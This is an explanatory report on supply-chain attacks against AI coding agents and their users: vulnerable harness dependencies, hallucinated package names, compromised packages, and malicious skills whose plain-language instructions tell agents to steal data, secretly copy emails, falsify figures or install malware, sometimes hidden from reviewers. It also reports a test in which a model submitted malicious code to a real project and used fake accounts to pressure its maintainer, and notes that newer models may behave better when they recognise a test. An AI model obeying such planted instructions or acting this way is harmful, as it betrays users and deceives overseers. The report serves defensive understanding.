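| Dependency entries scanned | 5,941 |
| Vulnerable package versions | 117 |
| Different CVEs in those versions | 303 |
| Cases in which normal use could reach the flawed code | 25 |
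| Cases with a confirmed harmful effect | 9 |

The nine cases involved only five different CVEs, because some of the harnesses shared the same vulnerable packages. The researchers again arranged the conditions, in one task by setting the save path for a screenshot to `../escape.png`, outside the intended folder. Even so, they could not confirm a harmful effect in 16 of the 25 reachable cases.

The tool OSCAR runs the same task with the vulnerable and the fixed version of a package and compares the results. It judged 48 of 50 test cases correctly. A plain reachability check found all 28 harmful cases but also flagged 16 of the 22 harmless ones.

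Three of the nine confirmed cases came from Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. Some users keep passwords for different websites in a file called `.netrc`, and the flaw could make Requests send one site's password to another. While OpenCode was working on a task to summarise an incident report, Requests sent the password to a server the researchers controlled. The tool's result then included the password, which became part of the next message to the model.

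A `.netrc` leak in Requests also accounted for 15 of the 47 reachable flaws that Li and colleagues found on ClawHub. They didn't include it among the types of flaw most relevant to agents, which looks too strict because the leak exposed passwords in three harnesses. However, it only affects users who have a `.netrc` file, and many don't.

### How agents choose versions

A coding agent also picks dependencies for the projects it works on, and a bad choice can stay in the project long after the agent has finished. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* compares 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people proposed in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories.

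| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| A fixed version was available at the time | 86.6% of the 924 | 83.3% of the 659 |
| Fixing it needs a major upgrade | 36.8% of the 924 | 12.9% of the 659 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

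Agents chose a vulnerable library version about one and a half times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to correct because they more often required a major upgrade, which often changes how a library works and can break the code that uses it. However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities people introduced were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

The last row of the table makes agents look worse than the evidence justifies. Pull requests by people contained almost ten dependency changes each, while those by agents contained fewer than two. This suggests that people were more often doing bulk upgrades, which fix many old flaws at once. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. They also did not check whether an attacker could reach any of the vulnerabilities, and their data are from 2025 or earlier.

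More recent agents still choose outdated library versions, partly because models learn the versions that were common in their training data. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks that called for a library without naming one, and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected library. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode did so in 39%.

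The results varied greatly with the type of package:

| Type of package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 runs outdated | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions has no command for adding a component, so the agents typed the version from memory. Both wrote `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, when the latest version was 7.0.1. For npm and PyPI, they usually ran a command such as `npm install` or `uv add`, which looks up the newest version. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

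Agents that look up the newest version of a package don't always use it. In one run, DeepSeek found that the newest release of a database library was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Sometimes an older version is the right choice, as when both agents picked old releases of Kotlin for a project that had to work with a very old version of Java.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count how many of the outdated versions had a CVE. The newest version also isn't always the safest, as the event-stream attack showed.

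Sharma and colleagues also built a hook, YUL, that checks each dependency against its registry before the agent can save it. If the version is outdated, the hook blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. After a block, the agents switched to the newest version in 93% of Opus runs and 96% of DeepSeek runs.

DeepSeek sometimes treated the hook's message as a possible attack, because it lacked information about the newer versions and OpenCode presented the message as a tool error without identifying its author. In one run it concluded that version 7 did not exist and that the message could be a prompt injection. Opus did not do this, because Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. An agent that reads everything as one stream of text can therefore obey an attacker or ignore a real security warning.

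### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and the installation normally fails. In slopsquatting, an attacker finds a name that models tend to invent and publishes a malicious package under it, so the next installation succeeds. This resembles the older trick of registering a misspelled package name, except that the mistake is a model's instead of a person's typo.

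Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models the same programming questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2024. The five, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the five tested models mentioned did not exist, compared with 2024 averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have hardly improved, but the one open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others.

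The five models had 104 invented package names in common. If the registry let an attacker take one of them, users of several companies' models could install the same malicious package. More than half of the 104 differed from a real package's name by a single character.

Invented package names are easy to overcount because, in Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program loads `opencv-python` as `cv2`. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted such names as inventions, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

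Attackers have claimed few of these names so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). One of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to stop attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

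If 4.5% of package mentions are invented and 1.1% of invented names get registered, roughly one mention in 2,000 would lead to a package that somebody registered after the model made up its name. This assumes that people register common and rare inventions equally often. An attacker would choose the common ones, which would raise the figure, but many of the registered packages would be harmless.

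Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. People registered the published names no more often than the others. But the study was too small to reliably detect anything less than a very large effect, such as an increase from 1% to about 10%.

Smaller models that people run on their own computers can do much worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that these models invented names in up to 10% of routine requests and in 40% to 73% of requests designed to provoke the mistake.

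Churilov tested models that only wrote text. An agent with registry access can look up a package name before installing it, and can try another package if the installation fails. Such an agent should install fewer invented names than the percentages suggest, though Churilov did not measure this.

Checking that a package name exists is not a complete defence, because the check passes once anyone has registered the name. In a harmless example from *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026), a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDFs may suggest `tabula`, which exists on PyPI but is an unrelated program for formatting text, last updated in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. YUL's hook has the same limit. In one test, it stopped Claude Code from adding a nonexistent package even though the user had told the agent not to check the registry, but it would have accepted the name if an attacker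 had already registered it.

Skills can spread an invented package name to agents whose own models would never have produced it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, `react-codeshift`, to a collection of 47 skills that a language model wrote and someone put on GitHub in October 2025. The name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the skills, in one case translating them into Japanese, until 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to run a package that had never existed.

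Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 with a harmless placeholder. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, mostly by services that copy or scan every new package, and then one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but download counts don't identify who or what downloaded a package.

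Agents can also pick up wrong names from websites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains whose `llms.txt` files, which websites publish as guides for language models, contained references that anyone could claim. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

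Instructions like the ones Eriksen found are easy to overlook because they are in a skill's text rather than its code. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills contain a risky installation instruction in `SKILL.md`, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Only about 40 have one in a separate installation script, which is where a scanner made for ordinary packages would look. The harness doesn't run either kind automatically, but the model may follow an instruction it reads in `SKILL.md`.

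## How have attackers used packages and skills against agent users?

Most of the flaws described so far were accidental, and an attacker has to find them before using them. Since 2025, attackers have also created their own means of access by taking over packages that agents depend on, planting commands in harness settings, and publishing malicious skills.

Most reports of these attacks come from companies that sell protection, and the biggest numbers in them usually count downloads or installations. A download may only be a mirror or a scanner copying a file, and the malicious part of an installed component may never run. Few reports count confirmed victims, meaning people or companies whose machines ran the malicious code.

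### Takeovers of trusted packages

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 searched each maintainer's infected machine for npm and GitHub credentials, then published infected versions of that maintainer's packages. A second wave in November 2025 infected hundreds more packages. In August 2026, researchers documented a variant named ChainDrop in hundreds of npm packages, including Keyv and Cacheable, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

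In March 2026, attackers took over two packages that many agent programs use. One was LiteLLM, the library Mini-SWE-Agent uses to call its models. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build process, and a few days later used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then put two malicious versions on PyPI, which searched for cloud keys, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and similar secrets. In one version, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

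A week later, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. The attacker published two versions with one added dependency, whose installation script installed a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The registries removed the malicious LiteLLM and Axios releases within hours. Axios normally has tens of millions of downloads a week, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people downloaded the two malicious versions in those hours.

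### MemTensor: from the release pipeline to the user's prompt

MemTensor makes memory software for agents. Its OpenClaw plugin finds relevant memories before the agent handles a prompt and saves new ones afterwards. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) combines reports from four security companies on how an attacker turned this plugin against its users in September 2026:

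1. The attacker pushed commits to MemTensor's code on GitHub that made the automated release workflow hand over its tokens for publishing to npm and PyPI.
2. The attacker published three malicious versions of the plugin on npm and one of a related package, MemoryOS, on PyPI. Each contained a hidden program named sckit, with variants for Windows, macOS and Linux.
3. On the user's machine, the plugin started sckit whenever OpenClaw's gateway started, and again whenever the plugin recalled a memory. MemoryOS started it as soon as a Python program loaded the package.
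4. The hidden program collected credentials and sent them to the attacker's server.

The attacker's program searched files and environment variables for credentials for npm, PyPI, GitHub, GitLab, AWS and other services. During a memory recall, the plugin also passed it the text of the user's prompt, which most packages never receive. If the prompt contained a customer's details or a password, the program would have received those too.

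The malicious plugin versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so whether the newest version contained the malware depended on the day a user installed it. The bad npm versions were still available when The Hacker News reported on the attack on 23 September. The malware also contained templates for installing itself in other packages, but nobody had established whether it had spread beyond MemTensor.

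npm's new block on installation scripts would not have stopped this plugin, because the malicious code ran only when OpenClaw used it. Trusted publishing would have left no long-lived token to steal. But as the TanStack attack showed, an attacker who controls a release workflow can publish without one.

### Tensorlake: a worm that reacts to a revoked token

Tensorlake, a cloud company, publishes an npm package that lets developers use its services from their own programs. At 01:20 UTC on 7 October 2026, the first malicious commit appeared on the main branch of the package's public repository under a maintainer's name. A day later, the repository's own release workflow published version 0.5.144 with the malware inside, so it would have looked to users like any other update from the company.

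The package contained a script that ran before installation and started a loader, which then started a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm. npm 12 would have blocked the script unless the project had approved it, so developers on older versions were at greater risk.

The worm collected npm and GitHub tokens, AWS and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, environment variable files, cryptocurrency wallets and data from messaging apps. It also installed a tool for extracting browser data. It then looked up which other packages the victim could publish and published infected versions of them with signed provenance that it generated. A user who checked only that a release had provenance would have accepted the infected versions.

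Revoking the stolen GitHub token immediately, the normal response to such a theft, could make this attack worse. A monitor on the machine kept checking whether the token still worked, and ran code supplied by the attacker if the owner revoked it. The Hacker News reports that the purpose was probably destructive, as in earlier waves. Isolating and cleaning the machine first is therefore safer, although it gives the attacker a little more time to use the token.

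### Agent settings as loot and as a foothold

The Tensorlake worm also stole configuration and MCP files for Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed. These files list the services an agent can reach, and developers often store the access keys in them. For example, if Dana's tracker server needed a key, she might write it into the declaration that starts the server. A thief who copied that file could use the key to read the company's tickets without going through her agent.

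Settings files can also bring malware back after a user has removed it. The worm wrote them for Claude Code and the VS Code editor into every repository it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in either program. Deleting the Tensorlake package would leave those files in place.

Claude Code's trust dialog provides little protection here, because the infected folders are the developer's own projects, which the developer has probably already trusted. If a planted file gets into a shared repository, colleagues who never installed the package could also run the worm.

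Some malicious skills use hooks for spying. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al.) describes a skill whose hooks watched every action the agent took, sent the results to outside servers and copied the agent's memory at the end of each session. Two other skills did nothing until a codeword arrived through the hook system. Hooks are useful to attackers because the harness runs them automatically, without giving the model a chance to refuse.

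They also found a skill that redirected all requests for Anthropic's models through the attacker's server. Users would still have received answers, but the attacker could have read every prompt, document and piece of code they sent.

Attackers can also use skills to plant instructions in an agent's memory. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) warned of skills that change how an agent behaves in later sessions. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gave examples of skills that tell the agent to save an instruction in its memory or configuration files, where it can remain after the user deletes the skill. VirusTotal did not count these skills because many harmless skills also write to memory, and simple rules could not distinguish them from malicious ones.

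Attackers can also distribute a modified version of the harness itself. In October 2026, an altered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared on Cursor's marketplace. An attacker who supplies the program that displays prompts and approvals has little need to plant a hook, and its settings give the user little protection.

### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

Attackers began uploading malware to ClawHub soon after it launched. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a second group of 386 to 31 January–2 February. All of them used the same control server.

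Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious software from marketplaces, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Attackers disguised the malicious skills as tools people might want for their agents. They presented 111 as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube tools, and gave 29 names similar to that of ClawHub's own program.

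The skill's documentation looked professional but told users to install a fake "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, this meant pasting a command into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, the prerequisite was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. It came in a password-protected archive that antivirus programs could not open.

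None of this required a flaw in OpenClaw. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a false prerequisite in 607 of them (86.3%). It describes most of the sample as ordinary malware repackaged as skills, and traces it to a few large campaigns. False prerequisites have long worked on people, but an agent that treats a skill's documentation as instructions may follow them without asking anyone.

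The six skills outside ClawHavoc were more varied. Two offered a working search tool for a betting market, but one added line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The line ran during a normal search, so anyone who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another skill was presented as a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's file of access keys to an outside address.

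The malicious skills Koi found made up 11.9% of the marketplace. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites a figure of about 17% from the antivirus company Bitdefender. Both rates are far above those that other teams confirmed in larger collections, probably because one attacker had flooded a small marketplace within days. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's rate would be six out of 2,522, or 0.24%.

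By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Koi has an interest in a high count, and it launched a scanning skill, Clawdex, in the same post. However, it published the names of the original 341 skills, and OpenSourceMalware's total of 414 for the same weeks is similar. Koi doesn't report how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

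In July, the antivirus company ESET reported a large rise in malicious toolsets for agents (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*).

### Skills that were clean when people installed them

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack through Skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the web hosting company Vercel. Someone with the username karli-paperclip copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and made the copies malicious after people had started installing them.

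| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied Paperclip's repository under a similar organisation name |
| 5 July | Skills.sh showed the first installations, when the skills were still harmless copies |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the copied program but left the skills alone |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills, one of which ranked eighth among the day's trending skills |
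| 13 July | The attacker published a similar stealer on PyPI, where researchers caught it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker tried PyPI again, and researchers caught the package within an hour |
| 30 July | The attacker added an installation script as another way to start the malware |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

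One attacker uploaded packages containing data-stealing malware to PyPI, where they stayed up for less than two hours. The same attacker's skills stayed up on Skills.sh for 22 days and contained only written instructions for the agent on where to get the malware.

The skills' main files described ordinary tasks. If Paperclip wasn't available, they sent the agent to a separate setup guide with instructions to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The guide described this as the only supported method and steered the agent away from the real Paperclip package. An agent opens reference files like this guide only when it needs them, so a skill could work normally for weeks before the harmful text entered the model's context. Some of the skills sent the agent to a guide in another skill instead of including their own.

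On macOS and Linux, the stealer checked 127 locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys, package-registry tokens, database passwords and the configuration of AI coding tools. Zenity ran the skills in an isolated environment and saw the malware collect credentials.

The installation counters on Skills.sh added up to more than 1.7 million for this family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported the number as downloads in its headline. Zenity warns that the counters don't measure unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Several of the skills each showed close to 300,000 installations. They came from one repository and referred to each other, so many users may have installed the whole set and added one to every counter. In that case, the set would have been installed closer to 300,000 times, including any repeat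 installations by the same person or automated system.

Even that may be too high. One of the copy's skills showed 2,264 installations when the copy was three days old, which is surprisingly many for an unknown account. The attacker could have used automated installations to raise the counter and get onto the trending list, though Zenity doesn't report any evidence of this. Some users also installed the skills before 11 July, when they were still clean, and the setup guide would have affected only people whose agent tried to install Paperclip.

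Zenity, which sells security for agents, announced the research alongside a free scanning service, AI Total (Zenity, 2026). Zenity said it had found dozens of other malicious skills. TechRadar reported that about 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw to deliver malware. The removals by Vercel and GitHub support Zenity's main finding, but they don't delete copies already on users' machines.

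The method was still in use in November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that had offered "improved" versions of well-known coding skills since July. Each skill contained a genuine, signed program that loaded a malicious file placed beside it, and that file installed a stealer on Windows. One of the skills was still on Skills.sh, and three security scanners had passed it.

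AIR, the security company that reported the campaign, counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, or copies of other repositories, so the count shows how far the files had spread, not how many people ran them. Another 20 were real developers' projects to which the attacker had added the malware using a stolen GitHub token, though the token was not necessarily stolen through one of these skills. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a test skill that AIR planted to show how far a skill can spread, which reportedly reached 26,000 agents.

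### What malicious skills do when someone runs them

Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills from two community marketplaces in January 2026. They first narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, using a scanner for risky code and a GPT-5.2 agent that looked for manipulative instructions. They then ran each candidate three to five times with different inputs and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as contacting an address that its documentation didn't mention.

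The two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of those cases. Most of the 605 skills they rejected were legitimate tools with sensitive functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's security.

The confirmed skills fall into two main types. Of these skills, 110 (70.1%) downloaded and ran outside code, usually to steal credentials. Another 16 (10.2%) tried to take control of the agent by overriding its instructions, and eight did both. One email skill told the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every message with several recipients and not to mention it to the user. A skill for the messaging service Slack forbade the agent from asking its user questions. Another skill copied a genuine presentation skill and added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files.

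Most of the malicious content was in prose documentation, which nobody would expect to do anything in an ordinary package. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded 632 uses of an attack technique across the 157 skills, with 84.2% in `SKILL.md` and 8.5% in code.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills. Each used a different company's name, and all 85 shared 26 lines, including a promise that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials. The publisher must have produced at least two-thirds of the credential-stealing skills. The percentages accurately describe what was on the two marketplaces that January, but because one publisher had so much influence on them, they are a poor guide to what the next attacker will do.

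Yang and colleagues disputed some of the 157 skills, but the count could also be too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 80 skills if the other unconfirmed candidates are similar. Another 93.2% contained something that triggered only under a condition the test never met. The study doesn't establish how many of these would have done harm, so the true number could be much higher.

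*MalSkills* searched more widely and also found mostly data theft. It flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of those 400, 89.8% stole data.

### Attacks written in plain language

Google's VirusTotal has a much larger collection of malicious skills. It analysed 35,878 submitted skills and classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. People are more likely to submit a file they already suspect, so this percentage is not an estimate of the share of malicious skills in marketplaces. VirusTotal sells services to companies, and its post recommends using VirusTotal to check skills before installing them.

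About 62% of the malicious skills, or roughly 4,100, contained no malicious code. They instead gave the agent harmful instructions in ordinary language. Such instructions may tell the agent to download conventional malware, but they can also cause harm using only actions the agent is normally allowed to take. For example, one skill for writing sales emails told the agent to send a hidden copy of each message, along with the user's research file, to an outside address. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or an infected program because the agent already had permission to send email.

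Attackers sometimes use skills to falsify an agent's answers rather than to steal. One skill for looking up World Health Organization figures included an instruction to report zero for malaria in Nigeria, whatever the real number. A scanner that looks for stolen credentials or unusual network traffic would not flag it.

Most attackers did not bother to hide these instructions. VirusTotal found concealment in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%):

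| Method | Skills | Why a reader may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 56 | The instruction comes after 78 to 825 empty lines, far below the apparent end of the file |
| Hidden comments | 28 | Web pages that display the skill leave the comment out, but the agent reads the raw file |
| Invisible characters | 6 | The text takes up no visible space in most editors |

VirusTotal calls these minimum figures because it counted a skill only if its system had flagged the concealed text itself as malicious. A few of the examples with invisible characters were harmless demonstrations. One was presented as a tool for detecting such hidden text. It contained instructions for the agent to remember a slogan and add it to every answer, and it ended with instructions for automated reviewers to mark the skill as safe.

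Since 98.6% of the malicious skills used none of these hiding methods, a careful person who opened the files could have seen the instruction or code. The attackers probably relied on people not looking, or on wording that made the instruction seem routine.

### How many people did these attacks harm?

Public reports rarely answer this. The figures that come closest are these:

| Attack | Published figure | What the figure counts | Known victims |
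|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub malware, early 2026 | 824 | Malicious skills that Koi found | No count |
| Copied Paperclip skills | More than 1.7 million | Installations added up across a family of skills | Unknown, according to Zenity |
| Fake "improved" skills | 487 | Public repositories with the malware | At least one stolen GitHub token |
| MemTensor | 4 | Malicious releases on npm and PyPI | MemTensor itself, but no count of users |
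| Tensorlake | 1 | Malicious release on npm | Tensorlake itself, but no count of users |

Victims are hard to count, so the lack of counts doesn't mean there were few. Data-stealing malware may finish within seconds and delete itself, and a company that later finds an intruder in its cloud account may never trace the intrusion to a skill that an employee's agent installed. Marketplaces could narrow the estimates by publishing how many users installed a malicious version while it was available. The attackers' servers would have the best records, but researchers seldom get access to them.

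### A model that attacked a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

The fake accounts resemble those used in the xz attack, which targeted a single project and took more than two years to prepare. An agent that can write code and run several accounts could try the same kind of attack on many projects at once.

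The model was tested with internet access and without the safeguards that normally restrict its use for cyberattacks. The incident shows that a current model can attempt such an attack without a person choosing the target, but because the test conditions were unusual, it doesn't show how often an agent would do so in everyday use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

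The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

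## What do vetting, pinning, permissions and sandboxes fix, and what do they miss?

Marketplaces vet components before or soon after people install them. Pinning determines which version arrives, and permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do with it. These defences help to different degrees with honest flaws, unsafe settings and malice:

| Defence | Honest flaw | Unsafe setting | Malice |
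|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Finds some | Covers permissions that a skill requests, but not the user's own settings | Finds known malware and obvious tricks |
| Pinning | Preserves the flaw until someone updates | Corrects one, the missing version | Blocks later changes, but not malice already in the pinned version |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Correct the setting itself | Limit the damage |
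| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Makes a broad permission less dangerous | Limits the damage |

### What marketplaces check

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHub's early checks. VirusTotal scanned skills for known malware, and a language model checked them for embedded passwords and obvious prompt injection. ClawHub ran these checks after publication, so users could install a skill before the checks had finished.

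The checks also didn't compare a skill's description with its code, although an agent chooses a skill by its description. Mismatches between the two are fairly common in MCP servers. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 servers in which about 13% could perform high-risk operations that their documentation didn't mention.

SkillProbe divides an audit among several AI agents, which work in three stages:

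1. Existing scanners check the skill separately, and any one of them can block it.
2. One agent lists the abilities that the documentation declares, D(s), and another lists those in the code, C(s). Each ability is a pair of a resource and a type of access, such as "files, read". Abilities that appear in C(s) but not in D(s) are undeclared.
3. A simulator looks for skills that could be dangerous together, such as one that reads private files and one that sends data to outside addresses.

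The documentation for Dana's invoice-checking skill covers checking invoices against the tracker, but not the shell commands its code also runs. The second stage could use this mismatch to draw attention to the unsafe line, even though no CVE covers it. It couldn't show whether the author left the commands out on purpose.

Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on 2,500 ClawHub skills, and more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. Most of these failures can't be due to malice, since researchers who confirmed malicious skills by hand found that they made up at most about 2% of the skills in large collections. The failure rate may be high partly because any one scanner can block a skill. If five scanners each wrongly blocked 6% of harmless skills, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block about 27% of harmless skills.

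### A page that can change after the scan

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested marketplace vetting with a fake skill. The skill contained no malicious code, but it directed agents to an outside web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe, according to The Next Web. AIR promoted it with an Instagram ad and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only users' email addresses.

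The scanners' results were correct for the files they read. Daily rescans wouldn't have helped, because the files never changed. A marketplace could refuse any skill that takes instructions from an outside page, but blocking all outside content would remove many useful skills, because fetching it is common on ClawHub.

The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent components. But the weakness exists whatever the true figure is, and the copied Paperclip skills also exploited it.

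### Harm spread over several skills

An attacker can also split a harmful task among several skills. For example, one skill might label a serious warning as routine, and another might leave routine items out of the final summary. Either rule could be sensible by itself, but together they hide the warning from the user.

Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*. They required each case to meet three conditions:

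- Every altered skill passes a security scan when scanned alone.
- The skills together cause harm when a user makes a realistic request.
- Restoring any one skill to its original version removes the harm.

The system took real skills from ClawHub, altered them and tested the result in a sandbox. Three reviewers then checked each case, and 213 cases remained, with an average of 3.25 skills each. The attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs across OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but attacks still succeeded in 76.5% of its runs.

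The benchmark contains only cases that had already succeeded at least once, so the 89.4% doesn't mean that nine in ten attempts to build such an attack would work. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues call their results a stress test, not a forecast. The third condition held only approximately, because restoring one skill in a three-skill attack still left a success rate of between 13% and 18%.

Five scanners that examined one skill at a time passed between 87% and 94% of the altered skills. This was partly by design, because the team had used one of the five, Skill-Vetter, to reject detectable skills while building the benchmark. The results for scanners that examined all the skills in a case together are more informative:

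| Scanner | Original groups flagged | Altered groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, using fixed rules | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| SkillProbe's simulator, as rebuilt for the test | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| A language model reading all the skills at once | 11.8% | 17.0% |

An alert from any of these scanners is weak evidence that a group is harmful, because they flagged the original groups almost as often as the harmful ones. Four tools that monitored the agent while it worked did no better overall and missed between 82.5% and 91.8% of the attacks.

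A more promising scanner used a language model to describe what each skill would do, combine those actions and come up with a request that would make the combination harmful. It reduced the share of attacks that went undetected by more than 30 percentage points when each skill depended on the one before, but helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces of the attack.

The attacker must control at least two skills on the same agent. That is easiest if they come in one plugin, because the user then approves the whole set at once. Nobody knows how often this happens in real marketplaces.

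*Runaway Reaction* (2026) covers a related case in which an attacker combines unaltered, individually harmless skills to do harm within the permissions the agent already has. The attacker in that study chooses the skills and writes the request, so the attack matters for an agent that many people share, but much less for Dana, who makes those choices herself.

### What pinning fixes in place

Pinning protects against changes that somebody makes to a component after a team has reviewed it. It comes in several forms:

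| Method | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The named package | The packages it depends on |
| Lockfile | Every package in the project, including transitive dependencies | Anything the program downloads while running |
| Commit hash | All the files in one snapshot of a Git repository | Web pages the files link to, and packages that scripts download |

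A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, so changing even one character produces a different hash. Lockfiles usually contain a hash for each package, and the installer rejects a file that doesn't match.

Dana could pin the server to `@tracker/server@1.4.2` in her declaration, but `npx` would still install new versions of the server's dependencies. npm normally ignores the lockfile a package's author used during development. To pin those dependencies too, she could install the server in a folder with its own lockfile and have the harness start that copy. For the Python script, `uv lock --script check.py` creates a lockfile she can keep beside it.

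None of this would have stopped AIR's test skill, because the web page wasn't part of the pinned files.

Pinning also keeps old mistakes in place, as the `pip freeze` lists on ClawHub did.

*Pinning Is Futile* (Hao He, Bogdan Vasilescu and Christian Kästner, 2025) simulated npm installations at past dates and found that pinning direct dependencies, the packages a developer names, left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In larger dependency trees, it even increased exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm chooses versions for the remaining packages. This is a strong argument against pinning only direct dependencies, but a weaker one against a lockfile that fixes the whole tree, provided that somebody updates it.

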